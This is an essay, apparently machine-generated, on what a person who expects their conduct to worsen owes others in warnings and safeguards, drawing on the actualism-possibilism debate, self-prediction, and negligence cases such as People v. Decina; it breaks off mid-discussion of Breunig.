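# What an agent who may change owes in warnings and protection

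## Agents who may change, and what they might owe

Some agents have good reason to expect that they will later act worse than they would now choose to. A recovering gambler may relapse, a driver with epilepsy may have a seizure at the wheel, and a young idealist may become a middle-aged man with no time for the people he once meant to help. The ethical question is what, if anything, such agents owe in advance to the people they could later hurt. They might owe a warning, a safeguard, or nothing beyond trying to behave well when the time comes.

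In an invented example, a club treasurer used to gamble but has stopped. She alone controls the club's bank account, and the members know nothing about her past. Based on her history, she estimates a 10% chance that she will relapse this year. A relapse would cost the club £30,000, because she would bet with its money. The members' expected loss for the year is therefore £3,000, though their actual loss would be either nothing or £30,000. The question is what she owes the members today, given that she has taken nothing and does not intend to.

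There is a respectable case that she owes the members nothing yet. She is free not to gamble, she has resolved not to, and people who have overcome an addiction have an obvious interest in not disclosing it to every committee they join. But the members face a risk that she knows about and they don't, and she could reduce it this afternoon by ringing the bank.

*Preempting Oneself* (Katz, 1999) discusses a real case close to hers, taken from a biography of General Douglas MacArthur. The general's father, Arthur, was an army captain in New Orleans when a cotton broker who wanted to use army transport illegally left a large sum of cash on his desk and offered him a night with a woman. Arthur wired the details to Washington, paid the money into the Treasury and asked for an immediate transfer, explaining, "They are getting close to my price." Katz then imagines that Arthur's superiors refuse,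 and that he keeps imploring them to move him but eventually takes a bribe. Katz makes a strong case both for and against counting the warnings in Arthur's defence. He admits that he cannot settle the question, but leans, without much confidence, towards holding Arthur guilty.

### Warning, protecting, disclosing

A *warning* tells someone about a possible harm so that they can act on the information. If the treasurer describes her history at the annual meeting, she warns the members, who may then move the money, elect someone else or do nothing. A *protective measure* makes the harm less likely or smaller whether or not the person at risk does anything. Examples are instructing the bank to refuse any payment without a second signature and keeping most of the savings in an account that the treasurer cannot reach.

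*Disclosure* is broader than warning because it includes telling anyone that one's conduct may change. A treasurer who confides in her sister has disclosed the risk but warned nobody, because her sister has no money in the club. Arthur MacArthur's telegram was both a disclosure and a warning, because the men who read it ran the service he was close to cheating. The transfer he asked for would have been a protective measure.

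The last term is *directed duty*, a duty that an agent owes to a particular person. Breaching it wrongs that person, who can usually waive it. In an example from de Kenessey (2024), if I stamp on your sandcastle, I do something wrong and I also wrong you. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, someone who owes a friend $5 for a coffee has to pay unless the friend waives the debt by saying that the coffee was a treat. The entry also separates a duty *to* someone from a duty *regarding* someone. A man who promises a friend to give up tacky hats has a duty regarding himself, but he owes it to the friend.

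The treasurer may likewise owe the members a duty regarding herself, to stay out of betting shops. If she also owes them disclosure, each member has grounds for complaint if she keeps quiet, even in a year when no money goes missing. The members could also hear her out and tell her to carry on as before. If her duty is instead undirected, a general requirement to take care with other people's money, she may do wrong by keeping quiet without wronging any member, and it is not clear that anyone has the standing to release her from it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a duty directed. Some tie it to the interests of the person who benefits, others to that person's standing to demand performance or waive it.

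### Four ways of changing

The treasurer fears one kind of change, but an agent can go wrong later in at least four ways. These differ in what the agent before the change (the *earlier agent*) can expect from the same agent after it (the *later agent*). The terms don't assume that the two are different persons. The earlier agent can count on the later one to see its own act as a failing only when the later agent's will fails.

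The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes the standard case of a failure of will as acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment about which option is better overall. The treasurer places the bet while thinking that she should not. Because she still agrees with her earlier self, she may answer a friend's phone call, confess the next morning, or feel relief when the bank turns down the payment.

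*Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) quotes the philosopher Richard Holton, who holds that the central cases of weakness of will are failures to act on one's intentions, in particular when one drops an intention that one should have kept. On his account, the treasurer could be weak-willed even if she had persuaded herself that one small bet was harmless. "Failure of will" here keeps the older meaning, and the invented treasurer would know that she was doing wrong, though people who relapse in real life will not always know this.

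**A change of values.** In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. When the older man does ask for her consent, he thinks that he was wrong at twenty-five, not that he has lapsed. Reminding him of his old ideals is useless because he remembers them but no longer holds them.

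Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who says, "never give me cigarettes, even if I beg". Most people would agree that begging does not cancel the smoker's request, and Parfit explains that addiction "clouds judgment". The Russian's judgment need not be clouded, so whether his wife may do what he now asks depends partly on whether he is still, in the sense that matters, the man to whom she gave her word. An agent planning ahead therefore needs a safeguard against changed values that works even if its later self opposes the safeguard, thinks clearly and knows all its weak points.

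Katz discusses a driver who runs someone over during an epileptic seizure and a sleepwalker who kills her roommate. Neither makes a voluntary choice at the time, so the question in criminal law is whether the driver knew he was prone to seizures, and whether the sleepwalker knew her own history and locked her door. Moral responsibility depends entirely on the earlier agent's precautions, because the later agent makes no decision to judge.

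Katz contrasts these cases with that of an imaginary neuroscientist, Dr. Yu, who swallows a herb that makes people violent because he hopes to turn it into a life-saving drug. He hires reliable bodyguards, goes to a party, and hurls a sharp object at a screaming child, intending to kill the child. The guards only just deflect it. A defender might want to treat the outburst like a seizure, since Dr. Yu took good precautions and had good reasons. Katz constructs the reply that Dr. Yu was sane and acted voluntarily. The law ordinarily works back from the harm to the nearest culpable act, which is getting into the car for the driver and throwing the object for Dr. Yu.

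Katz leaves the case open because he also sees the force of judging Dr. Yu by the blameless decision to take the herb. If the reply holds, though, a relapse by the treasurer would be her own voluntary wrong, and no amount of prior care would make it an accident. Whatever she owes the members now adds to her duty not to take the money and cannot replace it.

**An alteration by someone else.** Suppose the treasurer's doctor is about to move her to a new drug that makes some patients gamble. The later treasurer might bet in misery, with a clear conscience, or in a daze, so an outside alteration can produce any of the other three changes. It differs from them because another person controls whether it happens and may hold the only evidence that it could. If the doctor says nothing, the treasurer cannot warn the members, because she does not know about the danger. If the doctor tells her, both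 of them can act to prevent the harm, and it is no longer obvious how much of that responsibility is hers.

### Three duties that are easy to run together

The treasurer has a duty not to take the club's money. She may also have some duty to help if she learns that a stranger is about to defraud the cricket club down the road. Arranging a second signature today fits neither duty, because it would prevent a harm, as helping the cricket club would, but one that she herself would otherwise do.

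Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, discusses failures of this middle duty under the name "letting oneself do harm". Her main case, taken from Jason Hanna, concerns an agent who this morning poisoned a teapot from which a victim drinks every afternoon. The victim will die unless the agent warns her. Unruh uses two variants to test how strong the duty to warn is. In the first, the agent has time either to warn her victim or to save two strangers from drowning, and intuitively she should warn the victim. In the second, two people will drink the tea, and the agent can reach them in time only by running over a stranger trapped on the road, which intuitively she must not do. Unruh concludes that, other things being equal, the reason to prevent harm one would otherwise cause is weaker than the reason not to do harm, but stronger than the reason to prevent harm unconnected to oneself.

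The agent can be a person or an institution, such as a city council that bought faulty railway switchboards years ago and now declines to replace them.

But the treasurer, unlike the poisoner, has not yet acted. Unruh argues that we have special obligations to people we will foreseeably wrong, just as we do to people we have already wronged. On her view, someone prone to drunk driving ought to book a cab before going out, even if donating the fare would have saved a life. She also sees no moral difference between an agent who has just poisoned a drink and one who knows that a compulsion will make her poison it in five minutes unless she pours it away.

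Two objections bear on the treasurer's case. The first is that nobody can owe anything special to people she has not yet wronged. Unruh disagrees, but adds that even if this were right, the agent may still have an indirect obligation to keep herself from incurring such debts. That would give the treasurer a reason to act, but she would not owe this duty to the members, so a member who discovered her silence could not say on that ground that she had wronged him. The second objection comes from the philosopher Ingmar Persson, who suspects that it is morally self-indulgent for an agent to care more about the rights violations she commits than about everyone else's. Unruh replies that wronging people, or being about to, ties the agent to those people in particular, which a concern for her own moral purity does not.

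That answer is plausible for the cases Unruh uses, but in most of them the harm is close to certain. When she makes the agent unsure whether the tea contains arsenic or sugar, the lowest probability she considers is 75%. In the treasurer's case it is 10%. The five-minute poisoner also acts under a compulsion, while the treasurer can refrain. So Unruh's ranking shows that a duty of the middle kind exists and roughly where it ranks, but leaves open whether a small chance of a wrong the agent would commit freely is enough to trigger it.

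Tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for harm, generally does not require a bystander who knows of a coming wrong to tell anyone. Bachar (2024) argues against this rule and for a duty to warn. But the treasurer is not a bystander to her own relapse, so even if the rule stands, it would not excuse her in its usual form.

### Why the bare possibility of change is not enough

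Nearly everybody's values change over time, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew observes in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), and some ordinary decisions, such as becoming a parent or emigrating, are very likely to change them. Anyone's will may also fail. If the mere possibility of acting badly later created a duty to warn, each of us would owe a warning to everyone we deal with, and the warnings would be useless because they would contain only what people already know about human beings.

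The club's members know that treasurers sometimes steal, but they don't know what this treasurer knows about herself. Suppose that one treasurer in a hundred would do the same damage in a given year. Members with no specific information about their treasurer should then expect to lose £300, while she has reason to expect a loss of £3,000. Any duty she has to speak or to protect them must rest on that difference, so the term *changing agent* covers only an agent with specific evidence that its later conduct may harm people in ways it would now reject. The question of how much evidence is enough has come up most often in the law of negligence.

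### Where the arguments come from

No single literature covers all this. Katz remarked in 1999 that cases like Arthur MacArthur's had attracted moral theorists much less than philosophers of weakness of will and economists who study rational choice. The dispute between *actualists* and *possibilists* comes closest to treating the subject directly. Actualists hold that what an agent ought to do now depends on what she would in fact freely do later. Possibilists hold that she ought to do her part in the best course open to her, even if she would not complete it. An actualist would therefore plan around the treasurer's 10%, while a possibilist would ask why she does not simply plan not to gamble.

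A related debate concerns *self-prediction*, which means forming a belief about one's own future conduct from evidence, as an observer would. The philosopher Berislav Marušić regards it as a kind of bad faith. Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, think it is sometimes a good basis for a decision and sometimes not. They start from two of Stephen White's cases. A woman who expects to say something cruel if she phones her mother on Mother's Day may reasonably send a card instead. Pierre, who expects to leak a friend's secret sooner or later, cannot use that prediction to justify leaking it today for profit. The treasurer's second signature seems more like the card, but she, like Pierre, expects to betray a trust.

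Other arguments come from more distant fields. Work on promising concerns what people may count on once an agent has led them to expect something. Work on personal identity, and on what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change a person's values, concerns how much authority an earlier self has over a later one. Psychiatry uses a version of the Russian's document called the self-binding directive, in which a patient asks in advance for treatment that she expects to refuse when ill. Since the 1970s, beginning with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, American courts have had to decide what a therapist owes to a person whom a patient threatens. The therapist in those cases has to warn of a danger that someone else poses, whereas the treasurer is also the source of the danger.

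## Whether expecting to do wrong creates a duty now

Suppose the treasurer tells the annual meeting that she may gamble with the club's money this year. A member could fairly reply, "Then don't," since nobody will force her to. The member might add that if she is able to leave the account alone, she should resolve to do so, and that talking about her chances of gambling looks like a way of putting off that resolution.

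In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines a friend who has just come into a large sum of money. When you ask what he will do with it, he says he will probably lose it at the track. He agrees that savings or home repairs would be better, but says he is only making a prediction, which anyone who knows him would confirm. White thinks something has gone wrong, because the friend is speculating about a matter that is his to decide. The philosopher David Enoch, whom White quotes, gives a starker example. If I tell you that you ought to save a drowning child and you answer "but I'm not gonna", your reply hardly makes sense and does nothing to refute what I said.

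According to this objection, an agent who foresees that she will freely do wrong has one duty, which is not to do it. A warning only shifts the work of protection onto people who would not need it if she behaved properly.

Telling the treasurer to resolve not to gamble doesn't change her 10% estimate, because she has already resolved not to, and the estimate is of how likely she is to relapse anyway. This doesn't settle the objection, though, because its defenders doubt that she should be estimating her own free choices at all.

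### Why nobody says this to people with epilepsy

A driver with epilepsy can't prevent a seizure by deciding not to have one, so nobody accuses him of evasion when he tells a passenger about the risk. Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026) describes a genetic condition with a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but deciding to avoid it would be pointless. It is sensible to accept that the outcome doesn't depend on one's decisions and to plan around it. Hieronymi calls this the fatalistic attitude. The driver can take it towards his seizures, but not towards getting into the car, which he can decide not to do.

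The treasurer can't take it towards her gambling, because whether she gambles depends on what she decides. White builds this condition into his cases. No outside obstacle or pathological compulsion prevents the agent from doing the best thing, so if she fails, she will have freely chosen to. He points out that there would be no puzzle if we only had to manage compulsive or unintentional behaviour. We would be responsible for it as someone is responsible for an illness they caught after skipping precautions.

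It follows, oddly, that the less control an agent will have over the later act, the easier it is for her to justify a warning now. A treasurer with a true compulsion could warn the members much as the driver warns his passenger. The treasurer in the example could refrain, so she has to explain why she is warning people about the act instead of simply deciding against it. Many people with addictions presumably fall in between, and the objection weakens as their control does.

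### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the best-known version of the test case in 1986, following an earlier one by Holly Smith. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it. But if he says yes, he will keep putting it off, although nothing prevents him from doing it, and the book will get a very late review or none at all. If he says no, the editor will find a slightly less suitable reviewer.

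With invented values, accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting but not writing it is worth 0. Actualists conclude that the reviewer ought to decline, because if he accepted, he would in fact not write the review, and the outcome would be worth 0 instead of 5. Possibilists conclude that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that both sides can agree that he is able to write the review. They disagree about whether "accept and write" is among the options that determine what he ought to tell the editor today.

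The main objection to possibilism is that someone who follows it can bring about the worst outcome. In Smith's version, the professor has to comment on a graduate student's paper before a job talk. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's harsher version, the student never gets the comments, receives no job offers and commits suicide. Possibilists must still hold that Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to read the paper. They usually reply that he also has a conditional obligation to decline if he isn't going to read it.

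A friend who knew Procrastinate would surely advise him to decline, which looks like further evidence against the possibilists. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that the friend should give this advice but denies that the advice is true. He compares the friend to someone advising an ornery child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. This is a fair defense of the friend's advice, but it doesn't help Procrastinate much, because he has to advise himself and can't do it by telling himself something false.

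Actualists face the complaint that they let people off too easily. *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson 2019) describes Gabi, who has $500 that could save three lives tomorrow. She knows that if she still has the money tomorrow she will freely spend it on a tablet, so she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong. If actualism is correct, she has done nothing wrong, since keeping the money would not have saved anyone. Worse, actualism implies that Tammy ought to torture a cat for five minutes now if she would otherwise freely torture it for ten minutes later. Timmerman and Swenson suggest ways an actualist could still blame Gabi and Tammy, but Gabi looks much like the treasurer the irritated member has in mind.

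In Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism, what Procrastinate ought to do depends on which options we compare. He ought to accept and write if we compare complete courses of action, but he ought to decline if we compare only the two replies he can send today. They therefore deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Critics object that Procrastinate can't tell which of these obligations to follow when he replies.

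In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore raises a different objection to Jackson and Pargetter, which he credits to Jacob Ross. Alice is about to serve a love rival a glass of arsenic. She could instead serve water, or drain cleaner, which would maim the rival without killing her. If Alice doesn't serve drain cleaner, she will serve arsenic. Serving drain cleaner is therefore better than not serving it, so on Jackson and Pargetter's account she ought to serve it. Portmore calls this absurd because water is just as available. He proposes not treating Alice's plan as a fixed fact, since she controls it now as fully as she controls which glass she picks up.

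This remedy leads to *securitism*, Portmore's middle position, on which the agent should consider only what she can now secure. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman call a course of action *securable* if the agent can now form an intention that would in fact lead her to carry it out. If a firm decision today would get the review written, Procrastinate ought to accept, and his record is no excuse for declining. But if he would put the work off whatever he intended today, he can't secure the 10 and ought to decline.

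Portmore adds that the intention must not depend on an attitude the agent ought not to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* illustrates this with a man who could ensure at two o'clock that he won't eat pizza at six, but only by coming to believe, irrationally, that his life depends on it. Under Portmore's condition, he has no obligation at two to eat the healthier meal. Critics of securitism object, much as critics of actualism do, that someone whose vices are so entrenched that no intention formed today would survive them ends up with a lighter obligation than someone with a better character.

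Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, defend a hybrid view that uses two moral "oughts", and they claim it keeps the benefits of actualism and possibilism without their problems. Applied to this case, it would seem to mean that Procrastinate ought to accept and write in one sense of "ought" and decline in the other. But he has only one email to send, so the hybrid is not much help unless he knows which "ought" should govern it. Timmerman and Cohen say elsewhere that ethicists have yet to work out which view is correct.

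### Accepting with a warning

Suppose that, besides giving a plain yes or a plain no, Procrastinate can accept and tell the editor truthfully that he has let people down before, so that she can line up a substitute. If he then writes the review, the outcome is worth 9, because the editor went to some trouble for nothing. If he fails, the substitute's review appears a little late, and the outcome is worth 4.

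If he is certain to fail, an actualist will still tell him to decline, since 5 is more than 4. But if he accepted last month and can no longer withdraw, he ought to warn the editor, since 4 is more than 0.

Real people are rarely certain to fail. Timmerman and Swenson note that one can restate the cases with an agent who is only very likely to act badly. White describes an approach, taken from Jackson, on which the agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, given how likely she is to make each later choice. If *p* is the chance that Procrastinate writes the review, accepting silently has an expected value of 10*p*, accepting with a warning has an expected value of 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 5*p*, and declining has a value of 5.

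| Chance that he writes it | Accept silently | Accept with a warning | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 8.5 | 5 |

The warning is the best option when the chance is between 20% and 80%. Below that range, he should leave the job to somebody else, and above it, the warning isn't worth the editor's trouble.

The odds make no difference to a possibilist. Procrastinate ought to accept, write the review and say nothing, because the best course is worth 10 and the warning would reduce that to 9. If the warning didn't reduce the value, he could give it or skip it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem that Timmerman and Swenson raise against possibilism. Apathetic Andy will give to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for such giving, and he finds philosophy tedious.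 He could play video games tonight and still give tomorrow, which would be just as good, but if he played, he wouldn't give. A possibilist has to accept that he may play. So possibilism, which looks like the stricter view, excuses people from precautions that they would need only if they failed.

The possibilist can again add that if Procrastinate will accept and not write, he ought to warn the editor. This conditional duty is hard to apply when he thinks he is as likely to write as not, because he doesn't know whether the condition holds.

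A securitist has another reason to favour the warning. Perhaps Procrastinate wouldn't keep a private resolution but would keep one if he also gave the warning, because he couldn't bear to see the substitute's name in print. The warning would then let him secure an outcome worth 9 that he couldn't otherwise secure, so he ought to give it. On the hybrid view, one "ought" presumably still favours accepting without a warning, while the other depends on what he is forecast to do.

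The treasurer is in the bottom row of the table, with a 90% chance of behaving well, but a relapse would cost far more than preventing it. If a second signature would cost the club £100 a year in inconvenience and would certainly prevent the £30,000 loss, it is worth having on expected value when the chance of a relapse is above one in 300. Her chance is one in ten. I find it hard to accept the possibilist's view that the £100 is a waste because the best course open to her is not to gamble and not to bother anyone.

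### Whether she may use the forecast at all

Actualists and possibilists mostly argue about what an agent ought to do given all the facts, whatever she believes. The member who says "Then don't" objects instead to how the treasurer reasons. He thinks she should not reason from a prediction of what she herself will freely do.

One argument for his side comes from Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed can't sensibly treat the likelihood that she will stay there as a reason for or against getting up, because she can make the forecast false by getting up. White accepts this, but says it applies only to the choice the agent is now making. If the treasurer were standing outside a betting shop, her 10% would give her no reason to go in or stay out. But this afternoon she is deciding whether to ring the bank, which is a different choice, so the argument doesn't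 apply.

A deeper charge is bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for a kind of self-deception about one's own freedom. Hieronymi finds two versions of it in Sartre. In one, a person pretends that a prediction has settled what he will do, although he will still have to decide when the time comes. In the other, a gambler treats his decision to stop as if it fixed the future without any further effort from him. The member suspects the treasurer of the first. But his own advice could lead her into the second, if she keeps quiet because she has resolved not to gamble and therefore regards the matter as closed.

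Marušić has the most developed version of the charge. He says an agent commits *epistemic evasion* when she settles whether she will do something that is up to her by looking at evidence about herself instead of the reasons for and against doing it. As Schwenkler and Bierson explain, he thinks she should treat evidence of past failure as evidence of difficulty. Someone thinking of giving up his morning coffee may consider that it would take willpower and interfere with his work, because these are practical reasons, but he may not decide against it on the ground that he would probably fail. Marušić also allows a gambler to stay away from casinos because he would probably give in there, since the gambler has already decided not to gamble and is now working out how to keep to that decision.

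On this account the treasurer may certainly ring the bank, but it is less clear that she may tell the members her figure of 10%. Marušić holds that one can't rationally intend to do something while believing there is a significant chance one won't, and the same problem arises when people promise against the evidence. If 10% is significant, a treasurer who sincerely intends not to gamble could tell the members that it will be hard for her, but not that she may well fail, so they would learn less than they would from the number.

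White replies that the treasurer can make her forecast without denying her responsibility. In the Mother's Day case, you can't settle today how you will speak to your mother, because you suspect that you will abandon any resolution once she is on the phone. You can still admit that making the cruel remark would be your own free choice. White agrees with Marušić that something is wrong when you can't rely on your own decisions. But he thinks that the fault is in you and gives you a problem to deal with, and ignoring the evidence would not make you more reliable.

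He also denies that people who consider the odds must stop caring about their reasons. In his example, a man named Green has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in, he will probably leave without confessing. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

Hieronymi starts with what she calls the happy cases, where people confidently expect to do what they think they should. A witness may agree to take the stand partly because she is sure she will tell the truth, and nobody thinks this improper. If an agent may rely on evidence of her own steadfastness, it is hard to see why evidence of her weakness should be ruled out just because it is about her. In the unhappy cases, Hieronymi thinks the trouble is that what the agent expects to decide conflicts with what she wants herself to decide. She regards this as an ordinary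 kind of weakness of will, which calls for a good strategy.

When no strategy will secure the best outcome, she thinks the right response depends on the stakes and the risk to other people. Oedipus, whose resolve never wavered, may do best to defy the oracle. Procrastinate is being irresponsible if he merely redoubles his resolve, and would do better to decline. Working around a predicted bad decision can be a way of acknowledging one's defects and taking responsibility for them.

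Schwenkler and Bierson add an argument from consistency. Suppose you are offered a well-paid job as a firefighter, and you are much less brave than the person who will get it if you refuse. If you were advising a friend on whom to hire, you would take a candidate's cowardice into account, so you should take your own into account too. Otherwise you would be allowing for everyone's weaknesses except your own. I think this is the best answer to the member. He would want to know about a gambling history before voting for a treasurer, and it would be strange if she were the only person at the meeting who had to ignore it.

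### What she may use it for

Even if the treasurer is allowed to consult the forecast, she can misuse it. Pierre may be right that he would have leaked his friend's secret eventually.

White explains the difference between Pierre and the Mother's Day caller by comparing three options. The best is to call your mother and be kind, the second-best is to send an email, and the worst is to call and be cruel. Your reason for preferring the email to the cruel call is that it spares her feelings. That isn't a reason to prefer the email to a kind call, so it doesn't conflict with doing the best thing, and you may act on it.

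Pierre's best option is to keep the secret for good, his second-best is to reveal it now, when he can gain popularity from it, and his worst is to reveal it later for nothing. Popularity is a reason to tell now rather than later, but it is also a reason to tell now rather than never, and his duty to his friend defeats it in that comparison. White holds that the reason then stays defeated when Pierre compares telling now with telling later. An agent who expects to fail may settle for second-best only if the other reasons are enough by themselves. White calls this a constraint against opportunism because it stops people from using their expected wrongdoing to get what they would otherwise have to give up.

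Pierre may not leak the secret today even to cheer somebody up, so selfishness is not the essential fault. But White thinks he might be justified in revealing it now if he expects to blurt it out later in a way that would do his friend far more damage, since wanting to protect her reputation is fully compatible with keeping quiet. Hieronymi reaches a similar conclusion without focusing on Pierre's attitude to his own flaw. She thinks an agent who plans for second-best should still reason from the considerations they would want to act on if they could count on themselves.

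Schwenkler and Bierson think White's rule excludes too much. In one of their examples, a billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if you finish a marathon in six months. You doubt you would do the training, and registering would mean missing your child's piano recital. If the best course is to register, train and finish, then the recital is a defeated reason, and under White's rule you may give it no weight in deciding to decline. They find this implication incredible.

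They also return to the firefighter, who is now slightly weaker physically than the next candidate as well as less brave. Public safety now counts a little against taking the job even if the firefighter would act courageously, so they argue that White has to treat it as a defeated reason and ignore the danger from cowardice too. White seems to have an answer, since he could separate the lives at risk from cowardice from those at risk from physical weakness, and only the latter would count against the best course. The recital is a harder case for him.

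Their own explanation relies on a distinction drawn by Elizabeth Anscombe. A *reason*, in her sense, identifies something good or bad that an act would bring about or avoid. For example, you shouldn't move a support because the shelf would fall. A *logos* (plural *logoi*) limits which acts you can consider at all. In chess, for example, you can't castle once you have moved your king, however much castling would improve your position. Promises, property rights and confidences work in a similar way, although most of them allow exceptions when the cause is serious enough.

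Expecting to fail can weaken a reason to act. If you would be too frightened to board the plane, you have less reason to accept a wedding invitation, and your friend would pay for an empty seat. But once you have promised to come, the same fear doesn't entitle you to accept a more convenient invitation for that day. Pierre treats his friend's trust as if it were a reason that expecting to fail could weaken. Schwenkler and Bierson contrast him with Leanne, whose friend tells her a harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it until the end of the night. If Leanne is fairly sure that she will lose, she may as well tell the secret when it will get a good laugh, because only money is at stake.

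The treasurer's duty not to take the club's money is a logos. She can't argue that because she will probably take it one day, she may as well take it during a lucky streak. But her choice about the second signature concerns a possible loss of £30,000, which is an ordinary reason, so she may weigh the chance of that loss like any other risk. Schwenkler and Bierson would even let a man with a gambling addiction break his promise to attend a friend's anniversary party if he learns it will be in a Las Vegas casino, where a relapse could ruin his family.

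Schwenkler and Bierson hold that we should give our own likely faults the same weight as other people's. This is hard to reconcile with Unruh's view that an agent has a stronger reason to prevent harm that she would otherwise do herself. If Schwenkler and Bierson are right, the treasurer should treat the danger she poses as she would treat the same danger from her deputy. Unruh's view implies that she should give it more weight, and she shouldn't give it less on either view.

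The treasurer's position also matters. In Smith's version of the Procrastinate case, Schwenkler and Bierson suggest that a member of the department may have to say yes to the student and then immediately arrange whatever will make sure he delivers. If nothing would work, they think he should resign. A professor at another university could decline. The treasurer is closer to the member of the department because she holds an office. If she can't make herself safe to hold the account, having warned people is not enough to justify staying on.

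### Honest warnings and advance excuses

So the treasurer may count her 10% as a reason to act this afternoon, and if the argument from consistency is sound, she has to. The member's reply still suits some warnings, depending largely on what the agent wants the warning to achieve.

Suppose she tells the members about her history and the circumstances of her past relapses, and hands round the bank's form for a second signature. She wants to protect their savings, as she would even if she were sure of herself. She still intends not to gamble, and she doesn't pretend that a relapse would be anyone's fault but hers. On the accounts of White, Schwenkler and Bierson, and Hieronymi, she has nothing to apologise for. Marušić wouldn't object to the form, though he might object to the number.

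The warning may also help her keep her resolution. White calls acts that improve the agent's chances of doing what she should *agency-supporting*, and he includes asking other people for support. Patty, in his example, neglects such an act: she is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet so that she won't have wasted $10 if she starts again. White is unsure whether we need a separate principle to condemn her, because keeping the packet also makes a relapse more likely, which may be enough to condemn her.

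Patty's case helps explain what is wrong with a treasurer who warns the members only so that they can't complain afterwards. White's rule against opportunism doesn't obviously apply to this treasurer. She will have no blame to escape if she never gambles, so wanting to escape blame gives her no reason to prefer another course to the best one. Like Patty, she is insuring herself against the consequences of failing. If having warned the members makes her feel easier about betting, the warning makes failure more likely. And if she thinks a later bet will be less her own doing because she predicted it, she is in bad faith in Sartre's sense.

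The rule does apply to a Procrastinate who cites his record whenever an editor sends him a dull book. His forecast may be accurate, but he is declining because he would rather do something else, and the reasons for writing the review already outweighed that preference. It helps to check whether he gives the same warning when the book looks fun.

Motives are usually mixed, so an agent who had to purify hers before speaking might never speak. White's rule doesn't require this. The treasurer can set aside her wish to be treated more gently if things go wrong, and ask whether her other reasons would justify the warning. An expected loss of £3,000 to people who know nothing about it probably would. But if she used the warning to get something from them, it might amount to a threat.

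Arthur MacArthur's telegram easily passes the test, because sending it made the next offer harder for him to take. In Katz's imagined sequel, the warnings are still sincere, but Arthur takes the bribe freely. On White's account, foreseeing a free act does not make the agent less responsible for it.

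## Duties that come from creating a danger

Even if the treasurer may treat her 10% as a reason to ring the bank, she may not owe anyone the call. The members would also be glad if she repainted the clubhouse, but they have no claim to that. The simplest argument that they do have a claim to the second signature is that she is putting their money at risk by keeping sole control of the account while knowing something about herself that makes this dangerous.

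The argument draws on an old distinction in the law of negligence, the part of tort law that deals with carelessness. People generally have to take reasonable care that their own activities don't injure others, but they generally don't have to save strangers from dangers they didn't help create. So the treasurer may be free to leave things as they are if her inaction is only a failure to rescue the members, but not if it is part of how she carries on a risky activity. Judges have often faced this question in cases about drivers who lose control at the wheel, because the driver is in no state to take care at the moment of the crash.

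### The decision to drive

On the afternoon of 14 March 1955, Emil Decina was driving alone through Buffalo, New York, when his car swerved onto the pavement, hit six schoolgirls from behind and broke through the brick wall of a grocery. Four of the girls died. The opinions in *People v. Decina* (1956), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Actus Reus*, include the medical history he gave a hospital doctor that evening. He said he had four convulsions in 1950. After that he had 10 to 20 seizures a year in which his right hand jumped but he stayed conscious, and in 1954 he had four or five in which he blacked out. He took medication every day. On the afternoon of the crash, he felt his hand jerking and was trying to steer to the kerb when he lost consciousness.

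New York charged Decina under a statute against causing death by reckless or negligent driving. His lawyer argued that the indictment, even if true, described no crime, because Decina was unconscious when the car hit the girls. The state's highest court rejected this argument by four votes to three. Judge Froessel, writing for the majority, reasoned that Decina knew a seizure might strike at any time and knew what an uncontrolled car can do. By driving alone anyway, he "deliberately took a chance". Froessel compared him to a man who drinks before driving and hopes it won't affect him. A driver who has a heart attack with no earlier warning has not made that choice.

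The court still refused to restore Decina's conviction, because only his doctor's testimony showed that Decina knew about his seizures, and the law protected what he had said as a patient.

Judge Desmond, dissenting, pointed out that nobody can drive recklessly while unconscious, so on the majority's reasoning Decina must have been reckless simply by driving. He would then have committed an offence every time he drove, even without an accident. The same might be true of many of the state's five million licensed drivers, including people with diabetes, heart disease or a tendency to fits of sneezing, and none of them could know in advance whether their condition made driving an offence.

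This is a serious argument against sending people to prison under a vague statute, but the consequence that troubled Desmond is much easier to accept as a moral claim. If it was wrong for Decina to set out that afternoon, so was any earlier trip on which he knew as much and took the same risk, even if he got home safely. Similarly, a treasurer who keeps sole control of the account for a year, knowing what she knows, may have failed the members even if she never places a bet.

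### Warning signs the agent may misread

Decina had obvious evidence of his illness. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide what counts as a warning when an illness affects the driver's beliefs.

Erma Veith was driving when she began to follow a white light on the back of the car ahead. She believed that God had taken hold of her steering wheel. When she saw a truck coming, she accelerated to take off, because she thought she could fly like Batman. Breunig, the truck's driver, sued her insurance company after the collision and won. The company appealed, arguing that she had no warning that she might have such a delusion.

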